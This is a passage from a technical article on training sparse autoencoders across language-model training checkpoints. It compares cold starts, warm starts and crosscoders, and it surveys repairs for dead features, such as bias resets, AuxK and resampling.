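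Giving every cold start the same random seed appears to take fewer resources than other solutions, but it can produce misleading matches, as may have happened with McCann's decoder columns. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used one seed for every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection, and they suspect this helped another team match features between neighbouring layers.

### False births and deaths

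If two seeds share only a fraction $s$ of their features, matching will report births and deaths even when the model has not changed. With $s = 0.42$ and 1,000 features, a comparison of two SAEs for the same checkpoint gives 580 deaths and 580 births. If a fraction $q$ of features really survive between two checkpoints, and reproducibility is independent of survival, the observed match rate is

$$m = q\,s \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{m}{s}$$

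A match rate of 38% between checkpoints can occur with little feature turnover. If two seeds at the same checkpoint match at only 42%, the estimated survival rate is 0.38/0.42, or about 90%. Measuring the match rate between seeds, $s$, takes one extra SAE per checkpoint and layer, and plays the same role for cold starts as the null step does for warm ones.

Errors also build up along a lineage, because one failed match ends it. If seven SAEs were trained with different seeds on one unchanging model, and every feature had a 75% chance of matching at each of the six comparisons, only 18% of lineages would last to the end. The split that Gerasimov and colleagues found makes this loss less severe. If 52% of features match at least 95% of the time, those features alone keep at least 38% of lineages intact. The surviving lineages will then over-represent features that SAEs find easily.

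This affects one of Stecher and colleagues' findings. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the features with the broadest firing patterns at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of those with the narrowest. The model may discard narrow features, but part of the gap could appear even in a model that had stopped learning, because narrow features fire on few of the 20,000 sampled tokens and the rarest features reappear least reliably across seeds.

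The team tracks only features that fire on at least 0.5% of tokens, which raises agreement between seeds by leaving out most of the rare features. But it trained its SAEs only briefly, which lowers agreement.

The team repeated the analysis from independent initialisations, three more for Pythia-160M and two more for Pythia-410M. The number of persistent carriers varied by no more than 12%, and features that were broad from birth made up at least 70% of them each time. This supports the general pattern but does not show that the same features were found each time. The team also did not report the match rate between two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint, which is needed to correct the counts of births and deaths.

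The fortyfold fall in the birth rate also needs careful interpretation, because it depends partly on the lengths of the intervals compared. The study counts a birth event for every sampled token on which a new feature fires. In Pythia-410M, there were 1.41 million such events between steps 0 and 1,000 and 0.29 million between steps 1,000 and 10,000, a fivefold fall. Because the second interval is nine times as long, the fall per training step is 44-fold. Even if each comparison produced the same number of false births, their rate per step would fall ninefold.

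The first interval has a further problem because it starts from an untrained model. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, leaving mostly unstable ones. Two SAEs trained on step 0 might therefore hardly match each other, and most features at step 1,000 would then count as new regardless of what the model had learned. The early burst is probably real, because Xu and colleagues and Ge and colleagues also found rapid early change using other methods, but its size is uncertain.

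Cold starts therefore tend to overstate feature turnover. With a warm start, a feature that switches to another concept keeps its index and appears to have persisted, so this method tends to understate turnover.

### What each route costs

Let a full cold start cost 1 unit, and let a warm start need a fraction $f$ of that. For $N$ checkpoints at one layer, the two routes cost

$$C_{\text{cold}} = N, \qquad C_{\text{warm}} = 1 + (N - 1)\,f$$

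Now suppose that a share $p$ of the warm starts fail and a cold start has to replace each one. A failed link costs $f$ for the wasted attempt and 1 for the replacement, so on average

$$C_{\text{warm}} = 1 + (N - 1)(f + p)$$

This is lower than $N$ whenever $f + p < 1$, which puts the break-even failure rate at $p = 1 - f$. The number of checkpoints cancels out. If warm starts need 5% of the full budget, they save compute until 95% of them fail:

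| Checkpoints | Cold starts | Warm, none fail | Warm, 10% fail | Warm, 50% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| 57 | 57 | 3.8 | 9.4 | 31.8 |
| 154 | 154 | 8.7 | 24.0 | 85.2 |

Failures rarely eliminate the saving, but they reduce it quickly. For a long chain, the saving approaches $1/(f + p)$. With $f = 0.05$, that is 20-fold without failures and under 7-fold if one warm start in ten fails ($p = 0.1$).

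SAE-Track's late checkpoints correspond to $f = 0.05$, assuming a cold start needs as many tokens as SAE-Track's first SAE. For transfer between models of different sizes, Chen and colleagues measured savings of 30% to 50%, so $f$ is 0.5 to 0.7 and the break-even failure rate drops to between 30% and 50%. Both $f$ and $p$ presumably rise with the distance between checkpoints, but no published study measures how fast, so researchers can't yet use the formula to decide how far apart to space checkpoints.

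The formula also assumes that someone notices each failure immediately. If nobody checks until the end, one failed transfer may ruin every later autoencoder in the chain. Even then, a chain of 57 checkpoints with $f = 0.05$ takes only 3.8 units of compute, so a team could run the whole chain 15 times with the compute needed for 57 cold starts. Adding five cold-started controls along the chain to check for failures would raise the total from 3.8 to 8.8 units.

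Cold starts can finish sooner because they do not depend on one another. A team with 57 machines can train all 57 SAEs at once and finish in the time one takes. The warm-started chain must run in order and takes 3.8 times as long, although it uses a fifteenth of the compute.

### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A crosscoder gives features a common index without copying weights from one SAE to the next. Run the same token through every checkpoint, and let $x^{(t)}$ be its activation at checkpoint $t$. Each checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder, but all of them share one set of feature activations:

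$$f = \sigma\Big(\sum_t W_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}\, x^{(t)} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{(t)} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(t)} f + b_{\text{dec}}^{(t)}$$

Training minimises the sum of the reconstruction errors over all checkpoints, plus a penalty that grows with $f_i \lVert d_i^{(t)} \rVert$, the size of feature $i$'s contribution at checkpoint $t$. The decoder columns can have any length. If a concept does not exist yet at a checkpoint, a nonzero column for it there would add error and increase the penalty, so training shrinks the column towards zero. A feature whose column has lengths 0.02, 0.05, 0.9 and 1.0 at four successive checkpoints appears to have emerged at the third. The column's direction can also differ at every checkpoint, so a feature can still be tracked if it rotates.

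Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 800 million tokens. They also trained a separate SAE on each checkpoint with the same settings. The crosscoders and SAEs had about the same explained variance and L0 at each checkpoint. At the final checkpoint, the crosscoders explained slightly more variance than the SAEs at equal L0.

The crosscoder has an advantage in this comparison because its encoder sums information from all 32 checkpoints. When it reconstructs an activation from step 512, it can use the finished model's activations on the same token. A feature firing is therefore not evidence that the step-512 model has the concept, and only the decoder norm can provide that evidence. To test the norm, Ge and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each checkpoint's own activations to predict when a feature fires. The classifier's error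 had an average correlation of −0.87 with the decoder norm, so features with larger norms were easier to predict from that checkpoint alone.

Most features fell into two groups. Some existed from the start, dipped sharply and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000. At about the same point, most decoder directions became nearly orthogonal to their earlier ones. In the worked example earlier, a rotation of 75 degrees was enough to silence a feature, so an encoder inherited from before step 1,000 may detect little after it. The risk is clearest for features that already existed, because a feature that had barely formed has a very short decoder column before step 1,000, and the direction of such a column may mean little.

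### The price of a shared index

A crosscoder for $N$ checkpoints has $N$ encoders and $N$ decoders, and every training token passes through all of them. With the same number of features and tokens, it takes about as much compute as $N$ cold starts. For 32 checkpoints that is 32 units, compared with 2.6 for a warm-started chain with $f = 0.05$. It also has to hold all its weights in memory at once. The largest crosscoder that Ge and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M has 98,304 features and about 4.8 billion weights, some 30 times as many as the language model. They spread the checkpoints across several processors to train it. Adding a checkpoint later means retraining the crosscoder, whereas a chain of SAEs can be extended while the language model is still training.

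A team can lower the price by choosing fewer checkpoints. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints of three models with about a billion parameters each. They picked checkpoints where grammar scores or activations changed abruptly. A pair took about 6 hours on one A100 graphics processor and a triplet about 12. Each crosscoder had 16,384 features. These are some of the results, with checkpoints labelled by the number of training tokens:

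| Model | Checkpoints | Dead features | Loss added at each checkpoint, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128M, 1B | 9 | 0.00, 0.07 |
| Pythia-1B | 4B, 286B | 9 | 0.15, 0.48 |
| OLMo-1B | 2B, 4B | 0 | 0.08, 0.20 |
| OLMo-1B | 33B, 3,048B | 425 | 0.16, 0.35 |
| OLMo-1B | 4B, 33B, 3,048B | 101 | 0.12, 0.18, 0.43 |
| BLOOM-1B | 55B, 341B | 12 | 0.18, 0.18 |

A dead feature here is one that never fired on the validation sample, which contained between 120,000 and 250,000 tokens (the paper's own figures differ). Bayazit and colleagues conclude that larger gaps between checkpoints lead to more dead features, but the evidence is thin. It comes mainly from the OLMo pair with 425 dead features, where training tokens increased 92-fold. Tokens increased 72-fold in the Pythia pair from 4 billion to 286 billion, but only 9 features died. The OLMo triplet spans an even wider range than the OLMo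 pair and has a quarter as many dead features. At most 2.6% of features were dead, so joint training produced few dead features even across gaps far larger than those in SAE-Track.

### When decoder norms mislead

The L1 penalty can make a shared feature look specific to one checkpoint. Suppose a concept has strength 1.5 at a late checkpoint and 0.5 at an early one, and the penalty has a weight of 1. As in an ordinary SAE, the penalty reduces each contribution by 1/2. The crosscoder then reconstructs the concept with strength 1.0 at the late checkpoint and zero at the early one, so the concept seems absent from the early checkpoint even though it was already there. Ge and colleagues use a penalty that levels off for large contributions, which reduces this bias for strong features but still discourages weak ones.

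*ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to compare languages and historical periods, warns of this effect and of a second, in which training splits one shared mechanism into several features. As a baseline, it trains a null crosscoder with the same amount of data and the same settings.

The second problem also occurs across checkpoints. Ge and colleagues found three features in one crosscoder that all responded to long stretches of repeated text, but existed during separate, non-overlapping periods of training. Someone counting births and deaths would record three of each, although the model probably had one ability throughout. Ge and colleagues call such cases rare, but the number of fragments grew with the size of the dictionary.

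Alongside the relative decoder norm, Bayazit and colleagues estimate how much each feature contributes to a grammar task at each checkpoint, then divide by the total over checkpoints. One Pythia feature that responds to the noun "woman" scored 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34 at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, so its influence on the task dropped and then partly returned. To test the measure, they deleted important features one at a time. On one task, comparing the checkpoints at 128 million and 1 billion tokens, the relative size of the damage had a rank correlation of 0.93 with their measure and 0.32 with the norm. The gap was smaller in most other comparisons, and in a few the norm correlated slightly better.

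### Three kinds of dictionary for the same weights

*Learning to Read Out* (October 2026) compares a joint dictionary with SAEs trained on single checkpoints. It decomposes the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn a model's last hidden state into a score for each next token. In place of activations, it uses the rows of this matrix, which number 50,304 in Pythia-160M, one for each vocabulary entry. A feature therefore "fires" on a vocabulary entry, and the results may not hold for SAEs trained on activations from text.

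The study fitted dictionaries to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M in three ways. The separate and joint dictionaries below have the same number of features, and the last row shows the wider joint dictionary that the study used for its main analysis:

| Dictionary | Features | Parameters | Explained variance | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE for each checkpoint | 8,192 | 12.6 million each | 0.73 to 0.82 | 925 to 1,150 |
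| SAE for the final checkpoint | 8,192 | 12.6 million | 0.79 at that checkpoint | 1,088 |
| Joint, all 32 checkpoints | 8,192 | 403 million | 0.78 | 204 |
| Joint, all 32 checkpoints | 24,576 | 1.21 billion | 0.92 | 287 |

The joint dictionary reconstructed activations from all 32 checkpoints about as well as the separate SAEs did, with roughly a fifth as many active features. The final-checkpoint SAE, by contrast, failed on early checkpoints. The joint dictionary saved no parameters, since it has 403 million, the same total as 32 separate SAEs at 12.6 million each.

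The difference in L0 is partly due to settings. The separate SAEs trained for 100 passes over the rows and the joint dictionary for 300, and nobody tuned the two to the same sparsity. A fair test would compare explained variance at equal L0. Ge and colleagues did this for the final checkpoint and found a slight advantage for the joint dictionary.

None of these dictionaries had any dead features, but the test was easy to pass. A feature of the joint dictionary counted as dead only if it fired on at most one in a million combinations of row and checkpoint. There were 1.6 million combinations, so a feature that fired twice counted as alive.

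Explained variance was again a poor guide to usefulness. At the final checkpoint, replacing the real unembedding matrix with the narrower joint dictionary's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 3.76 nats. The study attributes the increase to scores that had roughly the right pattern but the wrong scale.

The study also tested the joint dictionary on eight checkpoints between steps 10,000 and 123,000 that were left out of its training, building an encoder and decoder for each by averaging those of the two neighbouring checkpoints. For Pythia-160M, explained variance stayed within 0.011 of its level at the checkpoints used in training. For averaging to work this well, the weights must change smoothly between checkpoints, which a short warm start also needs. The test does not cover the period before step 10,000, and the study finds that the unembedding matrix reorganises most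 between steps 512 and 1,600.

The choice of checkpoints can determine which features seem to die. In Pythia-1B, 24% of the joint dictionary's features were strong early in training and weak later. When the study changed only the set of checkpoints, fitting a new dictionary to 32 checkpoints that began at step 256, just 0.02% of features followed that pattern. In the original dictionary, 25% of features still peaked early and declined when measured only from step 256 onwards, so the missing early checkpoints do not by themselves explain the difference.

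## Repairing a warm start

Cold-starting every SAE avoids inherited dead features but gives up most of the compute that warm-starting saves. The alternative is to repair the inherited SAE, first by adjusting its weights before training and then, if necessary, by changing how it trains. Researchers developed the repairs below for SAEs with random initial weights. No published study appears to have tested them on an SAE inherited from an earlier checkpoint, so their value for a warm start is inferred from how they work.

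### Measuring the damage

The first step is to run the old SAE, without training it, on the same text at both checkpoints. A feature is newly silent if it fired at the old checkpoint and never fires at the new one. Because the text is the same, a small sample is enough. If a feature fired 20 times at the old checkpoint and its firing rate has not changed, the chance that it never fires on the same number of activations from the new checkpoint is about one in 500 million. A million tokens is therefore enough to check every feature that fires on at least one token in 50,000.

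The share of silent features, L0 and explained variance together suggest what went wrong:

| Silent features | L0 | Explained variance | Likely cause | First repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Low | Near 0 | Pre-activations no longer reach zero or the threshold | Scale, mean, then biases |
| Many | Unchanged, because TopK fixes it | Reduced | A few features fill the TopK places | Mean, then AuxK |
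| Few | High | Far below 0 | Features fire on the wrong inputs | Mean and rotation |
| Few | Normal | Slightly reduced | Modest drift, or new concepts | Ordinary training |

### Correcting scale and mean

Recomputing the normalising constant in Anthropic's January 2025 recipe at each checkpoint corrects a uniform change of scale, but it can do harm if the mean activation has grown. Suppose the mean has length 3, and each token's deviation from the mean has length 1 and is at right angles to it. If the mean doubles and the deviations stay the same, the typical activation length rises from 3.2 to 6.1. Rescaling to the old length then nearly halves the deviations, which are what the features detect. Measuring the length after subtracting the mean avoids this problem.

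To correct the mean, let $c$ and $c'$ be the centres of the old and new activations, and move the decoder bias by the difference:

$$b'_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + (c' - c)$$

Setting the bias to the new mean immediately restores the 0.6 that the mean shift removed from the feature's pre-activation in the earlier example. Otherwise the bias has to reach the new mean through training, which Simon and colleagues found can be very slow.

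They tested the equivalent correction on SAEs with random weights by setting the initial bias to the centre of the activations. These are the shares of dead features:

| Model and time of measurement | Without centring | With centring |
|---|---|---|
| ESM3, before training | 83% | near 0 |
| ESM3, after training | about 75% | near 0 |
| AlphaFold3, before training | 98% | under 5% |

Centred SAEs also learned more useful features. On ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 features captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 features captured 73. Centring made little difference on GPT-2 and Pythia because their offsets are already small. Between two language-model checkpoints, the benefit should depend on how far the mean has moved.

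The team uses the geometric median as the centre by default because it worked better than the mean on certain models. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. A few extreme vectors affect it much less than they affect the mean. If one activation in a thousand lies 5,000 units away from the rest, it moves the mean by 5 units but hardly moves the geometric median. This could matter in models such as Mistral, where a small share of tokens have very large norms.

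Even with centring, about 58% of features were still dead after training on Evo1, whose activations vary in only a few directions. Whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, left no features dead at initialisation. Simon and colleagues recommend it when the effective rank falls below about 2% of the layer's dimensions. Whitening also changes the coordinates, so an inherited SAE would need its weights converted to match.

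If the centred activations have turned as well, the Procrustes rotation described earlier should come next, before any change to individual features.

### Resetting the encoder biases

A feature can remain inactive after these corrections because the direction representing its concept has rotated more than the others. Its encoder bias, learned on the old activations, may now be too negative for the feature to activate.

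When the initial weights are random, Anthropic uses a sample of the data to set each encoder bias so that its feature fires on a fraction $10{,}000/n$ of inputs, where $n$ is the number of features. With 65,536 features, that is about 15% of inputs. About 10,000 features fire on each input at the start, and a sparsity penalty that rises throughout training reduces that number. Anthropic considers this initialisation important for avoiding dead features but gives no figures comparing training with and without it.

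These rates are unsuitable for a warm start, because a trained dictionary might have only 50 features active per token. A gentler version would restore each feature's own firing rate at the old checkpoint, $p_i$. Let $u_i = w_i \cdot (x' - b'_{\text{dec}})$ be the feature's pre-activation at the new checkpoint without its bias, and let $Q_i$ be the value that $u_i$ exceeds on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens. The new bias is

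$$b'_{\text{enc},i} = \theta_i - Q_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the feature's threshold, or zero for ReLU. For TopK, this sets how often a feature is positive, but the feature must still compete for a place.

The feature whose concept turned by 75 degrees had a bias of −1 and reached only 0.78 before the bias was added. If it used to fire on one token in a thousand, and $u_i$ now exceeds 0.7 at that same rate, its new bias is −0.7. Its pre-activation on the concept is then 0.78 − 0.7 = 0.08, so it fires and receives a gradient again.

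This method will make any feature fire, even one whose encoder row no longer points in a meaningful direction. After a turn of 90 degrees, the tokens with the highest $u_i$ may have nothing to do with the old concept. If the feature's activations at the two checkpoints on the same text have near-zero correlation, the feature fires but its old label no longer applies.

### Old thresholds and the SmolLM3-3B collapse

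Learned thresholds can be out of date too, and the collapse in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* shows how much this can matter.

The full-width SAEs failed on the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B. Their explained variance, interpolated to an L0 of 64, averaged about zero, and the worst run fell to −4.3. Every other type of SAE reached at least 0.99 on the same layer. The team held the thresholds constant for the first 80,000 of 450,000 training steps, and the failure began when the thresholds were allowed to change. The team ruled out the warm-up schedule and the auxiliary loss weight as causes.

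Dictionary width did not explain the instability either, because some earlier half-width runs had also become unstable. Training replaced the weights of dead features every 12,500 steps, and whether it also reset their thresholds separated every stable run from every unstable one. On a layer of Pythia-1B that was already stable, resetting thresholds made no difference, with 0.8% of features dead either way.

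A threshold learned with a feature's old weights may not suit its replacement weights, because their pre-activations can differ in scale. Suppose a feature's pre-activations used to reach 5 and it learned a threshold of 3. If the replacement weights produce pre-activations of at most 1.2, the feature is immediately dead again. If the old threshold was 0.1 instead, the feature may fire on far too many inputs.

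Inherited thresholds can have the same mismatch when the activations change. Researchers should rescale them where the activations are not normalised, and reset the threshold of any feature whose weights they replace. Resetting the thresholds of healthy features has no benefit and would change when those features fire. The evidence comes from one layer of one model, and from an SAE with separate thresholds for positive and negative activations, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

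New thresholds can also be too small. On Pythia-1B, starting them at 0.001 left 27% of features dead, compared with 0.8% in the reference runs.

### Resampling dead features

Resampling gives a dead feature new weights that point towards inputs the SAE reconstructs badly, so the feature can fire on those inputs and learn from them. This works regardless of why the feature died, because resampling discards the old encoder row. Targeting badly reconstructed inputs could also help the SAE represent concepts that the language model has learned but the old dictionary lacks.

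But resampling puts a new feature at the same index as the old one. If feature 512 detected legal citations at one checkpoint and resampling points it towards medical terms at the next, a plot of index 512 will look as if a single feature changed its meaning. Logging the index and training step of each replacement prevents this mistake. A feature that fires rarely can also look dead in a short sample, so it is safer to resample only after the bias corrections have failed.

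### The AuxK loss

AuxK, which Gao and colleagues introduced, keeps the dead features' weights and gives them a training signal. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the part of the activation that the SAE missed. The method takes the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead features with the highest pre-activations and uses them to reconstruct $e$:

$$\hat{e} = \sum_{i \in \text{selected dead}} \text{ReLU}(z_i)\, d_i, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2$$

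Gao and colleagues usually set $\alpha$ to 1/32 and $k_{\text{aux}}$ to a power of two (512 for GPT-2 small) near half the layer's width. By the end of training, almost no features were dead.

Later work found similar results. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) trained SAEs without the auxiliary loss and found 61%, 83% and 78% of features dead at three layers. Its main runs, which used the loss and had 65,536 features, had almost no dead features. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), no run had more than 3 dead features out of 16,384 at any recorded checkpoint.

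A short warm start needs a different definition of a dead feature. Those last runs counted a feature as dead only if TopK had not selected it in the last 10 million activations, and counted none as dead before training had processed that many. Under the same rule, AuxK would not run at all during a 5-million-token link of SAE-Track's chain, and would run only in the last third of a 15-million-token link. AuxK could work from the first step if it started with the list of silent features from the initial measurement.

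The number of dead features that can be selected at once also limits the repair. If 40% of a 65,536-feature dictionary is dead, only 512 of about 26,000 dead features can be selected on each input.

### Why AuxK misses features with negative pre-activations

AuxK applies ReLU to the dead features before using them, so a feature with a negative pre-activation contributes nothing to $\hat{e}$ and receives no gradient. AuxK can help a feature whose pre-activation is positive but too small for TopK to select, while the feature at −0.2 in the worked example stays dead.

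Simon and colleagues observed this limit on ESM3, where AuxK lowered the share of dead features from about 75% to about 25% before it levelled off. AuxK's main benefit was to stop features from dropping below zero when the others adjusted their activations; it did not make the bias learn the mean noticeably faster. Preventing these drops helps at moderate offsets, but when the offset is very large, most of the dead features have been negative since initialisation.

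*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* modifies the auxiliary loss so that these features also receive a gradient. It replaces ReLU, in that loss only, with a leaky version:

$$\phi(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z \ge 0 \\ 0.01\,z & \text{if } z < 0 \end{cases}$$

The team first tried the negative pre-activations unchanged, but the auxiliary reconstruction became 7 to 14 times as large as the error it was supposed to match. They also rejected softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, because it outputs about 0.69 when the pre-activation is zero, and thousands of these contributions add up.

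With the leaky version, a feature at −0.2 contributes −0.002 and receives 1% of the gradient a positive feature would get. Adam adjusts for gradient size, so if the leaky loss is a feature's only source of gradient, its weights can still move at close to the normal rate.

The team published only a small test of the leaky loss. On synthetic inputs, they confirmed that features that stayed negative received a gradient, but they did not compare dead-feature counts with and without the leak. Their full objective includes the leaky loss. If they also used it in the cold-started run that lost 41% of its features, the leak alone did not prevent collapse.

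### Penalising silence directly

Anthropic uses a different loss for features with negative pre-activations. Its pre-activation loss adds a small penalty whenever a feature is below its threshold:

$$\mathcal{L}_P = \lambda_P \sum_i \text{ReLU}(\theta_i - z_i)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The published formula uses the feature's output $f_i$ instead of the pre-activation $z_i$, but the name of the loss and Anthropic's description of its effect imply that $z_i$ is meant. The weight $\lambda_P$ is only $3 \times 10^{-6}$ because the penalty applies to almost every feature on almost every input. Anthropic found the penalty extremely helpful for reducing dead features but reports no counts.

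AuxK trains dead features to reconstruct the SAE's remaining error, while the pre-activation loss just pushes them to fire on any input. If the activations are centred, the pushes on the encoder row from different inputs mostly cancel, and the main effect is a steady rise in the encoder bias. With Anthropic's suggested learning rate of 0.0002 and its batch size of 32,768, Adam takes about 1,500 steps, or 49 million inputs, to raise a bias by 0.3. That is more than three times the tokens in one of SAE-Track's later links. Resetting the bias directly achieves the same rise before training starts.

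### Drawing new features where the activations vary

A replacement feature is likely to die again if it points in a direction where the activations hardly vary. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, developed Active Subspace Initialization to avoid this. The method finds the directions in which the centred activations vary most, puts them in the columns of a matrix $V$, and projects each random decoder column onto them:

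$$d_i \leftarrow V V^\top d_i, \qquad w_i = d_i^\top$$

The team usually kept 768 of 4,096 directions. They tested the method on the outputs of attention layers, which vary in fewer directions than the residual stream. These are the dead features in TopK SAEs with 32,768 features for Llama-3.1-8B, counting a feature as dead if it never fired over 10 million tokens:

| Layer | Standard training | AuxK | Active Subspace Initialization |
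|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 25,836 (79%) | 98 (0.3%) | 5,308 (16%) |
| 15 | 16,144 (49%) | 55 (0.2%) | 4 (0.01%) |
| 23 | 15,542 (47%) | 332 (1.0%) | 27 (0.1%) |

Active Subspace Initialization had the lowest reconstruction error in all three layers, even in layer 7, where it left far more features dead than AuxK. Wang and colleagues also found that, at larger scales, the features AuxK revived contributed little to reconstruction. A low count of dead features is therefore not enough to show that a repair has worked.

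The method helped little on the residual stream at layer 15, which varies in nearly all its directions. The benefit also disappeared when training began with many active features per token and gradually reduced the number, because the features drifted out of the chosen directions. This makes the method poorly suited to Anthropic's bias initialisation.

For a warm start, one could apply the projection only to dead features, using directions measured at the new checkpoint. This would suit layers whose activations have concentrated in a few directions, as happened late in training at layer 11 of Pythia-160M.

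The same study suggests that letting more features fire is a simpler repair for TopK SAEs. On the residual stream at layer 15, 46% of features were dead at an L0 of 32, 8% at 64 and 0.1% at 128. Raising $k$ for the first part of a warm start would let in features that narrowly miss selection. These figures come from separate SAEs, though, so the revived features might die again when $k$ is lowered.

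### Tying each encoder row to its decoder column

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, prevent dead features by constraining the weights. They noticed that in trained SAEs, the inner product $w_i \cdot d_i$ is close to 1 for many features but near zero for a substantial share. Features of the second kind were harder to interpret and less likely to reappear in another SAE. Their method keeps the inner product at exactly 1 by computing each encoder row from a freely trained vector $a_i$:

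$$w_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}\, d_i$$

If $d_i$ has length 1 and $a_i \cdot d_i = 0.3$, for example, the formula adds $0.7\,d_i$ to the row.

In standard ReLU SAEs with about 4,000 features on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, around 20% of features were dead, and aligned training reduced this to nearly zero. Aligned training also worked with TopK and larger dictionaries, and reconstruction improved. Making the encoder rows identical to the decoder columns, a stricter constraint, also reduced dead features but made reconstruction worse.

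Aligned training is unlikely to revive a feature that has died through drift. In the worked example, the encoder row and decoder column are equal, so their inner product is 1 before and after the concept turns by 75 degrees. The constraint is still satisfied even though both vectors are out of date. The method is better suited to the first SAE in a chain, where it could reduce the number of dead features that later SAEs inherit.

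### Optimiser state and learning rate

Adam stores two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. Wang and colleagues describe how outdated averages can harm features that seldom fire. With the usual settings, the first average loses 10% of its value per step and the second 0.1%. After thousands of silent steps, both are close to zero. If the feature then fires in one batch, the next update is

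$$\frac{0.1\,g}{\sqrt{0.001\,g^2}} \approx 3.2$$

times the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient $g$. The first average then keeps moving the weight for many more steps. If the feature doesn't fire again, the total movement is about 32 times the learning rate, all from one batch. A revived feature can therefore overshoot and fall silent again.

SparseAdam, a variant of Adam, updates a weight and its moving averages only when the weight has a gradient. Wang and colleagues combined it with Active Subspace Initialization and reduced dead features from 87% to under 1% in a dictionary of about a million features. Without SparseAdam, many features in a dictionary of that size were still dead.

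Someone who warm-starts an SAE can keep Adam's old gradient averages or reset them. The old averages come from training on the previous checkpoint and are meaningless for any feature with new weights, so at least those need resetting. But resetting all the averages disturbs weights that were already well adjusted, because Adam's first update after a reset moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about one full learning rate. Increasing the learning rate gradually from zero, called warm-up, limits the disturbance.

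The learning rate usually has to rise again. Anthropic lowers it to zero over the last 20% of training, so an SAE that resumed at that final rate would not learn. Each link in the chain therefore needs its own warm-up and decay. Wang and colleagues warm up over 500 steps, and Brzozowski and Chung over 1,000. At a batch size of 4,096, a link trained on 5 million tokens has only about 1,200 steps, so a 1,000-step warm-up would take up most of its training.

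Simon and colleagues note that large learning rates can kill features even when none were dead initially. A high peak learning rate probably also rotates decoder columns more when the language model has not changed. A peak below the one used for the first SAE is a sensible default, though no published study appears to compare learning rates for warm-started SAEs.

### Shrink and perturb

*On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2020), by Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams, reports a different weakness of warm starts in ordinary classifiers. Ash and Adams trained image classifiers on part of a dataset and then continued on all of it. These classifiers fitted the training images about as well as ones trained from random weights on the full dataset, but they were less accurate on new images.

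Their remedy, shrink and perturb, multiplies every inherited weight by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise $\epsilon$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \lambda\,\theta + \epsilon$$

The network keeps part of what it has learned but can change more easily. For classifiers, this recovered most of the lost accuracy while keeping much of the saving in training time.

The finding may matter less for SAEs, which are usually trained on each activation only once and so have little chance to memorise their training data. It is still a reason not to judge a warm start only by how quickly its training loss falls.

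Shrink and perturb is also a poor repair for dead features, because multiplying a feature's encoder row and bias by a positive factor cannot change the sign of its pre-activation. With a factor of 0.6, the feature with a pre-activation of 0.78 − 1 ≈ −0.22 moves to −0.13 and stays silent. Under TopK, shrinking all encoder weights and biases equally leaves the ranking unchanged. Shrinking the decoder bias by 0.6 as well would do harm, because 40% of the mean would return as an offset.

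Only the noise can revive the dead feature. If activations have a norm of 32 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight, pre-activations change by about 0.32. On a given token, that raises a pre-activation of −0.13 above zero about a third of the time. But the noise changes the pre-activations of healthy features just as much. Adding noise only to dead features would avoid this damage, and would be close to resampling them with random directions.

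### Choosing between continuing, repairing and restarting

Nearly every repair weakens the link between a feature's index and its meaning, which is the main reason for using a warm start to track features:

| Repair | What happens to feature $i$ |
|---|---|
| Rescaling, recentring, rotation | Keeps its meaning if the drift was uniform; otherwise it may fire on slightly different tokens |
| New encoder bias or threshold | Keeps its direction but fires on a different set of tokens |
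| AuxK, leaky AuxK, pre-activation loss | May revive on a different concept |
| Resampling, Active Subspace Initialization | Becomes a new feature under an old index |
| Aligned training, if added partway through a chain | Changes its encoder row, even if it was healthy |
| Shrink and perturb | Changes slightly, along with every other feature |

It therefore makes sense to try the repairs from the top of the table down, stopping once the SAE works. The cutoffs in the procedure below are judgements, because no published experiment has calibrated them.

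1. **Measure.** Run at least a million tokens through both checkpoints and the old SAE. Record newly silent features, L0 and explained variance.
2. **Correct the shared drift.** Adjust the scale and mean, and the rotation if the centred activations have an average cosine below about 0.9. Then measure again.
3. **Continue** with ordinary training if fewer than 5% of the previously active features are silent and L0 is within a factor of two of its old value. Use a fresh warm-up.
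4. **Repair** if between 5% and 30% are silent. Reset their biases and thresholds, then train with AuxK, giving it the list of silent features at the start. Use the leaky version if many pre-activations are still negative. Resample any feature that is still silent halfway through.
5. **Run a trial** if more than 30% are silent. Apply the same repairs and train with about a tenth of the tokens that a cold start would need. Train a cold-started SAE on the same checkpoint for comparison.
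6. **Restart** if, after the trial, the repaired SAE has at least 10 percentage points more dead features than the fully trained cold-started one, or explained variance more than 0.05 lower at a similar L0. Keep the cold-started SAE and begin a new chain from it.

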